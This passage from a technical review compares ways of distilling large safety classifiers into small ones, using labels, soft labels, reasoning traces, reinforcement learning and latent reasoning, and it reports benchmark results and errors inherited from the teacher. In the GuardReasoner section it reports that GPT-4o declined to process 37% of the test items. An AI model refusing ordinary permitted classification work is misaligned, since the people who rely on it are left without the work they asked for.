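| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8B | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.748 | not available |

The rise in AUPRC is several times the variation between runs, so it is real. The rise in F1 is about as large as that variation and may be due to chance. Random word edits, which take almost no compute, produced half of the AUPRC gain.

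The gain also comes entirely from two of the four test sets, both of which contain prompts without responses. AUPRC rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI's moderation data and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat. It barely changed on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with responses (0.881 to 0.884), or on WildGuardMix's own test data (0.834 to 0.827). When Lee and colleagues left out the copies without responses, average AUPRC fell to 0.763, lower than with no generated data. Much of HarmAug's benefit therefore seems to come from training the student on many prompts without responses.

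Lee and colleagues clustered the prompts by meaning to support their claim of greater variety. WildGuardMix alone formed 65 clusters, and the combined data formed 332. Part of that increase may come from having more prompts. As they increased the generated data from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, AUPRC kept rising, but by less each time. They suspect the gains shrank because the generated instructions were repetitive, since Gemma wrote each one without seeing its earlier ones.

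The choice of generator mattered little. Six different models produced students with average AUPRCs between 0.812 and 0.836, and the smallest generator gave the best one. The student's size and type mattered more:

| Student trained with HarmAug | Parameters | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, extra small | 71M | 0.759 |
| DeBERTa, small | 142M | 0.795 |
| DeBERTa, base | 184M | 0.809 |
| DeBERTa, large | 435M | 0.836 |
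| RoBERTa, large (an encoder) | 355M | 0.816 |
| Qwen2 (a decoder) | 494M | 0.706 |

The decoder was the largest student but performed worst. Lee and colleagues had picked an encoder because a classifier only has to choose between two answers.

On rented GPUs, the large DeBERTa student cost about a quarter as much to run as Llama Guard 3 and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 28.8. Its smaller size also makes it quicker to retrain when a new attack appears.

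The student had a higher average AUPRC than its teacher, mostly because of ToxicChat, where it scored 0.755 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.482. The student trained without any generated data already scored 0.684 there. The training examples had WildGuardMix's own labels as well as the teacher's verdicts, so the student did not learn only from the teacher. Lee and colleagues also say that the student beats Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation data, but this is less clear because they give two scores for the teacher, 0.887 and 0.875, and the student's 0.879 lies between them.

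### Hard labels and soft labels

Soft labels should, in principle, teach more. A hard label treats a prompt that the teacher scored 0.55 exactly like one that it scored 0.99. Developers can also adjust how soft the labels are with a setting called temperature, T, which divides the teacher's logit z (its score before conversion to a probability):

p_T = σ(z / T)

A teacher probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.75. As T approaches 0, the probability goes to 1, which is a hard label.

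Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures, and hard labels gave the best average AUPRC. One likely reason is that Llama Guard 3's scores are usually close to 0 or 1. Of the 16 generated instructions printed in their paper, 12 have a score of 0.98 or more, so their soft and hard labels are nearly the same. The few intermediate scores may reflect the teacher's quirks as much as real ambiguity. For instance, a request for a list of controversial historical figures and their beliefs scored 0.65.

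In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported no such advantage for Anthropic's linear probes, which performed similarly whether trained on hard labels or on soft labels from a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. But Lee and colleagues made both kinds of label from the same teacher's scores, while Anthropic's hard labels came from the pipeline that generated the examples. Anthropic's result therefore reflects the quality of its generated labels as much as the effect of using soft labels.

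For language models that write text, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that a mixture of hard and soft labels works better than either alone. It is unclear whether this carries over to safety classifiers, which usually choose between two verdicts, while a text generator chooses among thousands of possible tokens at each step. The choice of labels often depends on access, because a developer can only use soft labels if the teacher exposes its probabilities, and many commercial models don't.

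### A recipe for ordinary processors

da Cruz Filho and colleagues used hard labels only. Their encoders and half-billion-parameter decoder, described above, belong to a set of six students that learned from the same teacher. The set also includes two simple neural networks with about 4 million parameters each, and a model with no neural network at all, which counts words and letter sequences and weighs them.

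The training data consists of about 97,000 prompts from 19 public datasets. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 labelled all of them in about eight hours on a single graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The team chose it because it had the best F1 score and the fewest false alarms of the candidates they tested. They could not run models larger than 8 billion parameters, so they don't know whether a bigger teacher would produce better students.

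About 68% of the prompts turned out harmless, and self-harm, the rarest category, had only about 1,300 examples. A student could get a low loss on such data by almost never predicting self-harm. To prevent this, the team multiplied the loss on the positive examples of each category k by a weight:

w_k = min(12, √(negatives_k / positives_k))

For self-harm, which has about 96,000 negatives, the weight is about 8.6. The square root and the cap at 12 stop the rare categories from dominating training.

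The test set consists of 6,361 prompts that the teacher never labelled: 1,176 from the AILuminate benchmark, which serve as the reference set, 3,000 adversarially worded prompts, 1,585 for development, and 600 harmless prompts, many of which resemble violations. F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the seven harm categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

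| Model | Parameters | F1, reference set | F1, adversarial set | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (the teacher) | 8B | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1B | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Decoder (Qwen2.5) | 0.5B | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| Encoder (DistilBERT) | 66M | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
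| Encoder (MiniLM) | 22M | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| Word and letter counts | none | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| Recurrent network | 4M | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
| Convolutional network | 4M | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |

On adversarial wording, the two encoders do about as well as the teacher, though even the larger encoder has less than a hundredth of the teacher's parameters. On the reference set, the teacher does best, followed by the student that counts words. That student also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, which suggests that words associated with harm are common in both the reference set and the harmless prompts.

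Da Cruz Filho and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that small models' real advantage is fewer false alarms. Only the decoder flagged fewer harmless prompts than the teacher, 23 against 29 out of 600, and every other student flagged at least twice as many as the teacher. The decoder did clearly better than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The test also favored the students, because the 600 harmless prompts came from the same public collections as the training data, although the team kept those particular prompts out of training.

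To find out which steps in the recipe mattered, the team retrained the convolutional network with one change at a time:

| Training | F1, reference set | F1, self-harm | Recall, all harm | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.422 | 0.573 | 48.7% | 16.7% |
| Without class weights | 0.251 | 0.196 | 26.0% | 9.0% |
| Without corrections to the teacher's labels | 0.443 | 0.623 | 47.8% | 17.3% |
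| With 22,332 extra prompts licensed for research only | 0.427 | 0.645 | 50.0% | 19.3% |

Class weighting mattered most. Without it, the network labeled most prompts safe, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed about three quarters of the harmful prompts. The other changes had little effect on the reference score. The same kind of network scored 0.451 on the reference set in the main comparison, 0.029 higher than here, so a difference of 0.02 means little. The team concludes that a company can leave out data it is not allowed to use commercially with almost no loss of quality. The results are consistent with that, but they come from a single run of one of the weakest student models.

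### What the teacher and its students all missed

At the fixed threshold of 0.5, the teacher let through 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts, or 26%. The decoder let through 29% and the larger encoder 23%. The encoder's false-positive rate was twice the teacher's, so its lower figure may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag any prompt. In most of these errors, the model labeled a harmful prompt safe.

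The models did worst on harmful advice. Across the whole test set, every model had an F1 of about 0.20 on this category and caught only about 14% of the cases. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had widened the standard hazard of bad specialist advice (medical, legal or financial) to cover any harm delivered as advice. Such prompts often look innocent, or look like requests for help with a crime, which belong in another category. Since models from 4 million to 8 billion parameters all failed, the team argues that the definition is at fault and that more parameters would not help. They recommend going back to the narrow definition.

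Their experiment can't rule out another explanation. Every model they tested is either a version of Llama Guard 3 or a student of it. Llama Guard 3 assigns codes from its own list of hazards, and the team translated those codes into their seven categories. Only the code for specialist advice maps to the harmful-advice category, so the teacher could rarely label examples of the wider definition correctly. Students that never saw correctly labelled examples would all fail whatever their size, and their shared teacher would then explain the uniform failure. Testing a guard trained on other labels, or a student trained on examples that people had labelled under the wider definition, would help separate the two explanations.

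The decoder student also learned the teacher's tendency to assign only one category to each harmful prompt. Llama Guard 3, the teacher, assigned two categories to only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the commercially usable data, and the decoder student never did so on the test set. The encoders assigned more than one category in 4.5% to 8.2% of their harmful verdicts, because they score each category separately and more than one score can pass the threshold.

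### How a teacher's errors reach the student

A student cannot distinguish a teacher's mistakes from the rules it should learn. Random mistakes partly cancel out, as noted above, but if the teacher makes the same mistake on every similar example, the student learns it like any other pattern.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent labelling errors on a 395-million-parameter encoder that sorts messages, for example by sending customer requests to the right department. They replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones and tested on clean labels. Random wrong labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points from 86.9%. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when each wrong label was the option most easily confused with the right one, which made the errors consistent. Each figure comes from one training run on a non-safety task, but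 the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

Real labelling models make consistent errors of this kind. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and the same sentence with "they" harmless. All seven language models over-flagged "you", so a developer who compared labels from several of them would probably not have noticed the bias. A student trained on Haiku's labels for online comments would learn to treat "you" as evidence of abuse. Haiku did not show the bias in conversations with chatbots, so a guard for chatbots might escape this error.

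Overall agreement with people does not reveal such a problem. When Yue and Vance had models flag equal numbers of comments, Haiku agreed with the human raters more than Google's Gemma did. But Haiku's labels, unlike Gemma's, wrongly showed comments becoming more toxic deeper in a discussion, where replies contain "you" more often.

Training gives no warning either. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed this mathematically with small networks. In their model, a true rule t₀ decides the right answer, the teacher t lacks one ingredient of that rule, and the student s imitates the teacher. They track two errors:

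- imitation error = ½ · E[(t − s)²]
- true error = ½ · E[(t₀ − s)²]

E stands for the average over inputs. Hara and Hino prove that the importance of the missing ingredient does not affect the course of training or the imitation error, but does increase the true error. A developer who watches only the training loss therefore could not tell a good teacher from a bad one. If the imitation error is low and the true error is high, the problem is the teacher, whereas a high imitation error means that the student is too small or has not trained enough.

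Students do not copy their teachers exactly, though. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often disagree with their teachers, even when the student is large enough to match the teacher perfectly, and sometimes do better as a result. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely a language model copies its teacher and how well it performs on reasoning tasks. Earlier mathematical work that Hara and Hino build on shows that a student can surpass a teacher whose errors are random. But a student can't recover something the teacher leaves out every time.

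In another form of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them. *ErrOPD* (2026) reports that a language model trained this way could sometimes avoid learning a teacher's error that it had never made itself. But one student, which often ran past the end of a list and never stopped too early, stopped overrunning after training and began to stop too early, as its teacher did. Students that already made an error in as few as 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's rate of that error within 42 training steps. A safety classifier would probably seldom avoid its teacher's errors this way, because it has only a few possible verdicts and will already give the wrong one on some prompts.

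Developers can correct the teacher where they know the right answer in advance. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues could fix the missing personal-information labels because one of their datasets contained only synthetic personal data. Two other datasets contained only harmful requests, so any "safe" verdict on them had to be wrong. The team first rechecked those prompts with the smaller Llama Guard 3, which labeled about 140 of them harmful. They then used the datasets' own labels for 11 more and dropped the remaining 90. These corrections didn't measurably raise the scores, and they fix only the errors that the makeup of the data reveals.

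A teacher model relabeled the training data for the guardrail *Protect* (2025) and changed about 21% of the original labels. Its developers say that most of the changes corrected harmless items wrongly marked as failures. Without known answers, the disagreement could equally reflect careless original labels or an over-lenient teacher.

### Why the teacher must not label the test

A test set labelled by the teacher measures how well the student copies, and nothing else. Suppose that it contains 1,000 harmful prompts, and the teacher catches 740 of them, which is close to Llama Guard 3's rate above. The teacher's labels mark the other 260 as safe. The table compares two students that raise no false alarms on harmless text:

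| | F1 by the teacher's labels | Recall by the teacher's labels | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student that copies every verdict | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |
| Student that catches the same 740 and 100 more | 0.94 | 100% | 84% |

The second student is better, but the test counts its 100 extra catches as false positives and ranks it lower.

In one HarmAug experiment, Lee and colleagues used their student in place of Llama Guard 3 to guide a model that writes test attacks, which cut the running time from about 17 hours to 9. Llama Guard 3 then gave the resulting prompts an average harm score of 0.82, compared with 0.99 when it had guided the writing. Two older hate-speech classifiers, used in the same role, led to prompts that scored 0.00. The student is clearly a good stand-in for Llama Guard 3, even on prompts chosen because the student rated them harmful. But Llama Guard 3 had also labelled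 the student's training data, so the experiment counts a harmless prompt as a success if both models wrongly consider it harmful.

The same problem arises when one model generates both the training and the test data. Khan and Misri point out that their test labels carry the same kind of error as their training labels. To estimate how much this mattered, they had a model from another family label the 1,065 test items, and its labels differed from the original ones on 37. Their classifier was wrong on about 40% of those 37 items and 12% of the rest, so some of its apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. This check takes little work, and developers can also use it to decide which items a person should look at first.

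Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their test labels from the benchmarks. If the teacher, Llama Guard 3, had supplied the labels, the 26% of harmful prompts it missed would have counted as safe, and the test would not have shown that the students missed a similar share. A weakness of their test is that they mapped each benchmark's categories onto their own seven without checking the result against human judgement. They expect any mapping errors to affect the teacher and the students alike.

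## Learning from a teacher's written reasoning

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to make it sleep?" A classifier should probably flag this, because the user wants to drug someone else's animal. If the user had written "my dog", the question would be harmless. A student trained on verdicts alone sees two nearly identical prompts with opposite labels, and needs many similar examples to learn that it matters who owns the dog. A written explanation can state this directly.

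A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its verdict. Training on traces can teach a student more per example than training on labels, because a harmful-or-harmless label carries at most one bit of information, while a trace can run to hundreds of tokens that the student learns to predict. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) calls traces a richer form of supervision than labels. Much of a trace restates the prompt, though, so it adds less information than its length suggests. The teacher also usually sees the example's label before it writes, so its trace can explain the verdict but cannot correct it. If the label is wrong, the teacher writes an argument for the wrong verdict.

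### GuardReasoner

For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the dataset that much later work uses. They gave GPT-4o the prompts, responses and correct labels from four public safety datasets and had it explain the labels in the smallest steps it could. The resulting dataset has 127,544 examples and 460,659 reasoning steps, or about 3.6 steps per example. Each example has up to three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

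The students were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, each student learned to write the trace R and then the verdicts Y, given an instruction I, the prompt X and the response S:

loss = −log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

This loss weights every token in the answer equally. The 8-billion-parameter student writes about 260 tokens per answer, compared with about 17 for a version trained only on labels, so most of the loss depends on the wording of the reasoning.

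The second stage focuses on hard examples. The student answers each training example several times, with some randomness. Liu and colleagues keep the examples that it answers both rightly and wrongly, since these probably lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless. To find more, they trained three further models on different parts of the data and pooled the hard examples. This produced 23,000 pairs of right and wrong answers for the smallest student and about 15,000 for each of the others.

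The student then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one:

loss = −α · log σ(A − B)

A = β · log(P(right) / P_ref(right))

B = β · log(P(wrong) / P_ref(wrong))

P is the probability the student assigns to an answer, including its trace, and P_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the student assigns to it. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the student near the frozen copy. The weight α lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and is higher for examples the student got wrong more often. If the student misjudged the dog prompt in five of eight attempts, that example would count for more than one it misjudged twice.

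Liu and colleagues tested the students on 13 benchmarks: six for prompts, five for responses and two for refusals. The table gives the average F1 for each task on a scale of 0 to 100, with larger benchmarks weighted more heavily.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 1B | 77.7 | 79.1 | 88.5 | 81.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 82.5 |
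| GuardReasoner | 8B | 81.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 68.5 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | not public | 78.0 | 74.5 | 83.4 | 78.6 |

The largest student beats its teacher, GPT-4o, by 5.5 points (the abstract gives 5.74, but the scores differ by 5.47). GPT-4o had the correct labels when it wrote the training traces but not during the test. It also declined to process 37% of the test items, and Liu and colleagues counted each as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". The 21-point lead over Llama Guard 3 is also inflated, because Llama Guard 3 is not built to detect refusals. On the prompt and response tasks alone, the lead is about 14 points.

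To see how much the traces contributed, Liu and colleagues trained the same base models on labels only. These are the average F1 scores across the three tasks:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, WildGuard's data only | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Traces | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Traces, then preference training | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

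Preference training added less than one point at every size. The traces appear to add between 4 and 16 points, but the label-only models are an unreliable baseline. The 8-billion-parameter label-only model scored 11 points lower when trained on more data, mostly because its F1 on refusals fell from 88 to 57, so something probably went wrong in that training run. WildGuard, which was trained on labels alone with the same data as the models in the first row, scored 82.0, only about a point below the 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces. This comparison is also imperfect because WildGuard starts from a different base model. The next section discusses experiments that remove only the reasoning, which are a better test of its effect.

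### Fewer examples and shorter traces

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA studied how much of this data a student needs. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and they also gave it the correct labels. They manually reviewed 100 traces and found repeated phrases, needless deliberation and mentions of the supplied label, which a student won't have when it is in use. They therefore filtered the traces with pattern-matching rules and a language model, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the bad ones.

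They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on WildGuard's data and tested it on familiar public safety benchmarks and on tests that each come with a custom policy. Some policies ban topics such as tax advice, and others allow content that a general safety policy forbids, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal case. The scores are average F1.

| Training | Public benchmarks | Custom policies |
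|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Labels, full dataset | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Traces, full dataset | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Traces, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Traces, 500 examples, 50 passes | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Half traces and half labels, reasoning switched on | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Half traces and half labels, reasoning switched off | 0.847 | 0.855 |

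With reasoning traces, 5,000 examples did as well as the full dataset on public benchmarks. With 500 examples, the result depended on how long training lasted. The student averaged 0.746, worse than the untrained model, after the same number of passes over the data as with the larger sets. It reached 0.828 after 50 passes.

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning classifiers need far fewer examples than label-only ones. Their experiments don't establish this, because they trained the label-only classifier only on the full dataset, and its performance might also have levelled off at 5,000 examples. The experiments do show that a developer who has chosen to train on traces can use a few thousand good ones instead of tens of thousands.

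The original traces averaged 15 sentences and about 300 tokens. When DeepSeek-R1 condensed them to a single sentence of about 15 tokens, F1 on public benchmarks stayed at 0.841. Compared with a classifier that writes no trace, one that writes full traces took 171% longer per item, and one that writes one-sentence traces took 35% longer. On custom policies, however, the one-sentence traces lost most of the benefit of reasoning, and F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.854. A classifier may need little reasoning for a familiar category, but it has to check an unfamiliar rule against the text clause by clause.

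Most of the custom-policy gain came from the policies that permit normally forbidden content, where F1 rose from 0.818 with labels to 0.882 with traces. On the policies that mostly ban topics, it rose only from 0.871 to 0.876. Sreedhar and colleagues also found a smaller gain when they repeated the experiment with a smaller student, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Traces raised its F1 on public benchmarks from 0.807 to 0.830 but left its custom-policy average almost unchanged (0.831 against 0.834). On the ban on tax advice, the Gemma student did much worse with traces (0.745) than with labels (0.874).

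The team also added traces for 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot has instructions about which topics to discuss. This raised the average on custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893 for the student trained on 5,000 examples. The dialogues contain no safety labels in the usual sense, but they train the student to apply whatever rule it is given.

The last two rows of the table come from one classifier that can run with reasoning on or off. Half of its training examples had reasoning traces and half had only labels, with a marker to show which kind of answer to give. With reasoning off, it ran as fast as the classifier trained on labels alone and did slightly better on public benchmarks. An operator could leave reasoning off for the standard policy and turn it on for a new one.

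### Rewarding verdicts instead of copying traces

A student that copies traces also copies the teacher's habits, and the developer has to pay for the teacher. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, avoided both by using reinforcement learning. Their classifier is built on Qwen2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters. Its instructions list the safety categories and require it to reason before giving a verdict. It never sees a reference trace. It writes several answers to each training prompt, and a simple program scores each one:

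reward = α · format + (1 − α) · accuracy

Format is 1 if the answer contains reasoning followed by a verdict in the required form, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 if the format is correct and the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise.

Training then compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt and makes the better answers more likely. With α = 0.2, four answers to the dog prompt might consist of two that are well formed and correct (reward 1), one that is well formed but wrong (0.2), and one in the wrong format (0). The average is 0.55, so training reinforces the two correct answers by 0.45 each and discourages the others by 0.35 and 0.55. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

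Zheng and colleagues trained on about 10,000 public examples, less than a tenth of GuardReasoner's data, and compared F1 on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GuardReasoner 8B | RSafe | RSafe without reinforcement learning | RSafe without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.668 | 0.652 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.718 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.780 |
| Aegis | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
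| SafeRLHF | 0.917 | 0.921 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| BeaverTails | 0.873 | 0.832 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| XSTest | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.374 | 0.474 |

RSafe and GuardReasoner both average about 0.82. Without reinforcement learning, RSafe averages 0.70, no better than the version that gives no reasoning (0.71), so asking a general model to think before it answers did little here. Combining reasoning with reinforcement learning helped most on XSTest, where the harmless items resemble harmful ones. RSafe's training data came from the same collections as four of the six benchmarks, so these scores mostly measure performance on familiar material.

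Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe and Llama Guard 3 on WildGuard's test set, which they had kept out of training. Both reached an F1 of 0.772. RSafe's F1 rose to 0.823 when it received the test set's own list of harm categories. Llama Guard 3 could have used the list too but did not receive it, so part of RSafe's lead may come from the extra information.

Sreedhar and colleagues tried the same reinforcement learning method on their own classifier, but its average F1 fell by 1.1%. They started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, while Zheng and colleagues started from a general model with no safety training of this kind. Reinforcement learning on verdicts may work better as a substitute for a strong teacher than as an addition to one. It also depends on the base model, because it can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces some of the time.

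### Reasoning without writing it out

All these classifiers write text before each verdict, and the delay depends heavily on how the operator runs them. For the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues report 36 milliseconds per query with software that processes many queries together. The 792 milliseconds cited earlier from *RealGuard* are for the same model in batches of eight, and Sai and colleagues measured 4,408 milliseconds. In latent reasoning, the classifier trains on written traces but writes only the verdict, doing its intermediate work in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position in a text.

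CoLaGuard, the model that Sai and colleagues built, learns this gradually from GuardReasoner's data. It begins as an ordinary reasoning classifier that writes the whole trace. Training then removes the first step of each trace and puts a latent position in its place, then does the same with the second step, and so on. At a latent position, the model receives no word as input. It receives a blend of its own previous hidden state and the words that this state makes likely. At each stage the loss covers only the text that remains:

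loss at stage k = −Σ log P(token | everything before it), summed over the remaining steps and the verdicts

A latent position can contain anything that helps the model predict the later steps and the verdicts. The final model uses six latent positions because about 80% of the traces have at most six steps.

Sai and colleagues tested CoLaGuard on five benchmarks for prompts and five for responses. The 8-billion-parameter version matched GuardReasoner's average F1 (83.78 against 83.77) and responded in 342 milliseconds, 12.9 times faster. Llama Guard 3, which does no reasoning, took 111 milliseconds. Sai and colleagues reported that CoLaGuard led Llama Guard 3 by 8.24 points, but one of their Llama Guard 3 averages relies on a misaligned row in a table by Liu and colleagues. With the correct figures, the lead is about 10 points.

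Cutting latent positions from the finished model lowered its average F1 from 83.8 with all six to 82.4 with four, 82.3 with two and 80.9 with none. The latent positions therefore help somewhat, but the model was far ahead of Llama Guard 3 even without them. This test probably overstates their value, since a model that learned to rely on six positions should do worse without them than a model trained without any.

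Averages can also hide a weakness on adversarial prompts. *RealGuard*, which presents a competing latent classifier, reports that CoLaGuard reached an F1 of 88.2 on 3,095 such prompts. A GuardReasoner model with 3 billion parameters, less than half CoLaGuard's size, reached 94.0, and RealGuard's own classifier reached 94.1 at the same size as GuardReasoner. RealGuard's training replaces the written reasoning with latent steps for one whole task at a time, and in use the classifier stops these steps as soon as it is ready to answer. Latent reasoning can evidently match written reasoning on adversarial prompts, although CoLaGuard's version did not.

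### LR-GUARD and its teacher

LR-GUARD learns from a teacher called ARBITER, whose traces have a different structure. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object to traces that justify a label the teacher already knows, because the student practises defending a decision rather than making one. For ARBITER's training data, Llama 3.1 8B read each prompt without its label and wrote the strongest harmless interpretation, then the strongest harmful one, then a comparison of the two. Islam and colleagues then trained the same model on this text and the correct labels. They averaged the loss separately over the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts of the answer so that the long reasoning would not outweigh the verdict.

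Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, turned those three pieces of text into latent ones. LR-GUARD adds 32 learned placeholder tokens after the prompt: 8 for the harmless interpretation, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. CoLaGuard computes its latent positions one after another, whereas LR-GUARD processes all 32 in a single pass. Its training loss has four main parts:

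loss = L_align + L_KL + L_guard + L_rebuild

- L_align = Σ (1 − cos(h_i, z_i)), summed over the three pieces of reasoning. It pulls the student's hidden states z_i towards the teacher's hidden states h_i, and is zero when they point in the same direction.
- L_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence introduced above, here between the teacher's and the student's verdict probabilities.
- L_guard trains the student on the correct labels and on the phrases that make a prompt harmful.
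- L_rebuild trains a second set of small added weights to write out the teacher's reasoning from the student's latent states.

When the teacher's verdict is wrong, training drops L_KL and the alignment with the teacher's comparison, and cuts the weight on the two interpretations to a quarter. This limits the spread of teacher errors described in the previous section, but only where the labels are right.

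Islam and colleagues trained one student on each of three datasets and tested each student on all three. The table gives F1 scores, with LR-GUARD's averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | ARBITER | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | LR-GUARD | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | ARBITER | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
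| WildGuardMix | LR-GUARD | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | ARBITER | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | LR-GUARD | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

LR-GUARD beat its teacher in six of the nine settings, but no difference exceeded 1.5 points and the average gain was 0.2 points, which suggests that the student matched the teacher's accuracy. Testing on a new dataset hurt performance far more than removing the written reasoning. The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, and the version trained on ToxicChat missed 37% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix.

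LR-GUARD took 0.5 seconds per prompt when handling one at a time, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER, making it 19.4 times faster. With 50 prompts at once, it was 10.9 times faster. These ratios are large partly because ARBITER is slow. LR-GUARD still took longer than Llama Guard 3 did in the tests by Sai and colleagues, but it spends most of its half second writing out the harmful phrases. It needs 70 milliseconds if it gives only a verdict.

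To check whether the placeholder tokens affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' hidden states with those from another prompt. States from a prompt with the same label generally made the model more confident in the correct answer, and states from a prompt with the opposite label made it less confident. The tokens therefore contain information that affects the verdict, but this doesn't show that the model uses them to do anything like the written comparison.

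### The dog prompt under each kind of training

The table shows what each method would do with the prompt about the neighbour's dog, which has the label "harmful". The traces are invented.

| Training | Input | What the student learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The prompt | Harmful |
| Traces (GuardReasoner) | The prompt | The user wants a neighbour's dog to sleep. The owner has not agreed to this. A wrong dose could kill the dog. Harmful |
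| Reinforcement learning (RSafe) | The prompt and a list of categories | Any reasoning of its own that ends in "harmful" |
| Latent reasoning (CoLaGuard, second stage) | The prompt and two latent positions | A wrong dose could kill the dog. Harmful |
| Latent reasoning (CoLaGuard, last stage) | The prompt and six latent positions | Harmful |
| Latent reasoning (LR-GUARD) | The prompt and 32 placeholder tokens | Hidden states close to the teacher's, then "unsafe" and the phrase "put in its food" |

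A label-only student might learn from this example that "neighbour" signals harm and then flag a question about which vegetables a neighbour's rabbit can eat. The trace steers the student towards consent and the risk of poisoning. By its last stage, CoLaGuard produces the same output as the label-only student, but it has already had to predict the sentence about the dose from the same starting point.

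RSafe's reward depends only on an answer's format and verdict, so an answer that reasons "dogs are dangerous, so this is harmful" gets the same reward as one that identifies the real problem.

### Reasons that a person can check

A trace also lets a person see why a classifier blocked something, which a score alone does not. An operator can use the trace to check whether the classifier applied the right rule, answer a user's complaint, or find a clause in the policy that the model keeps misapplying.

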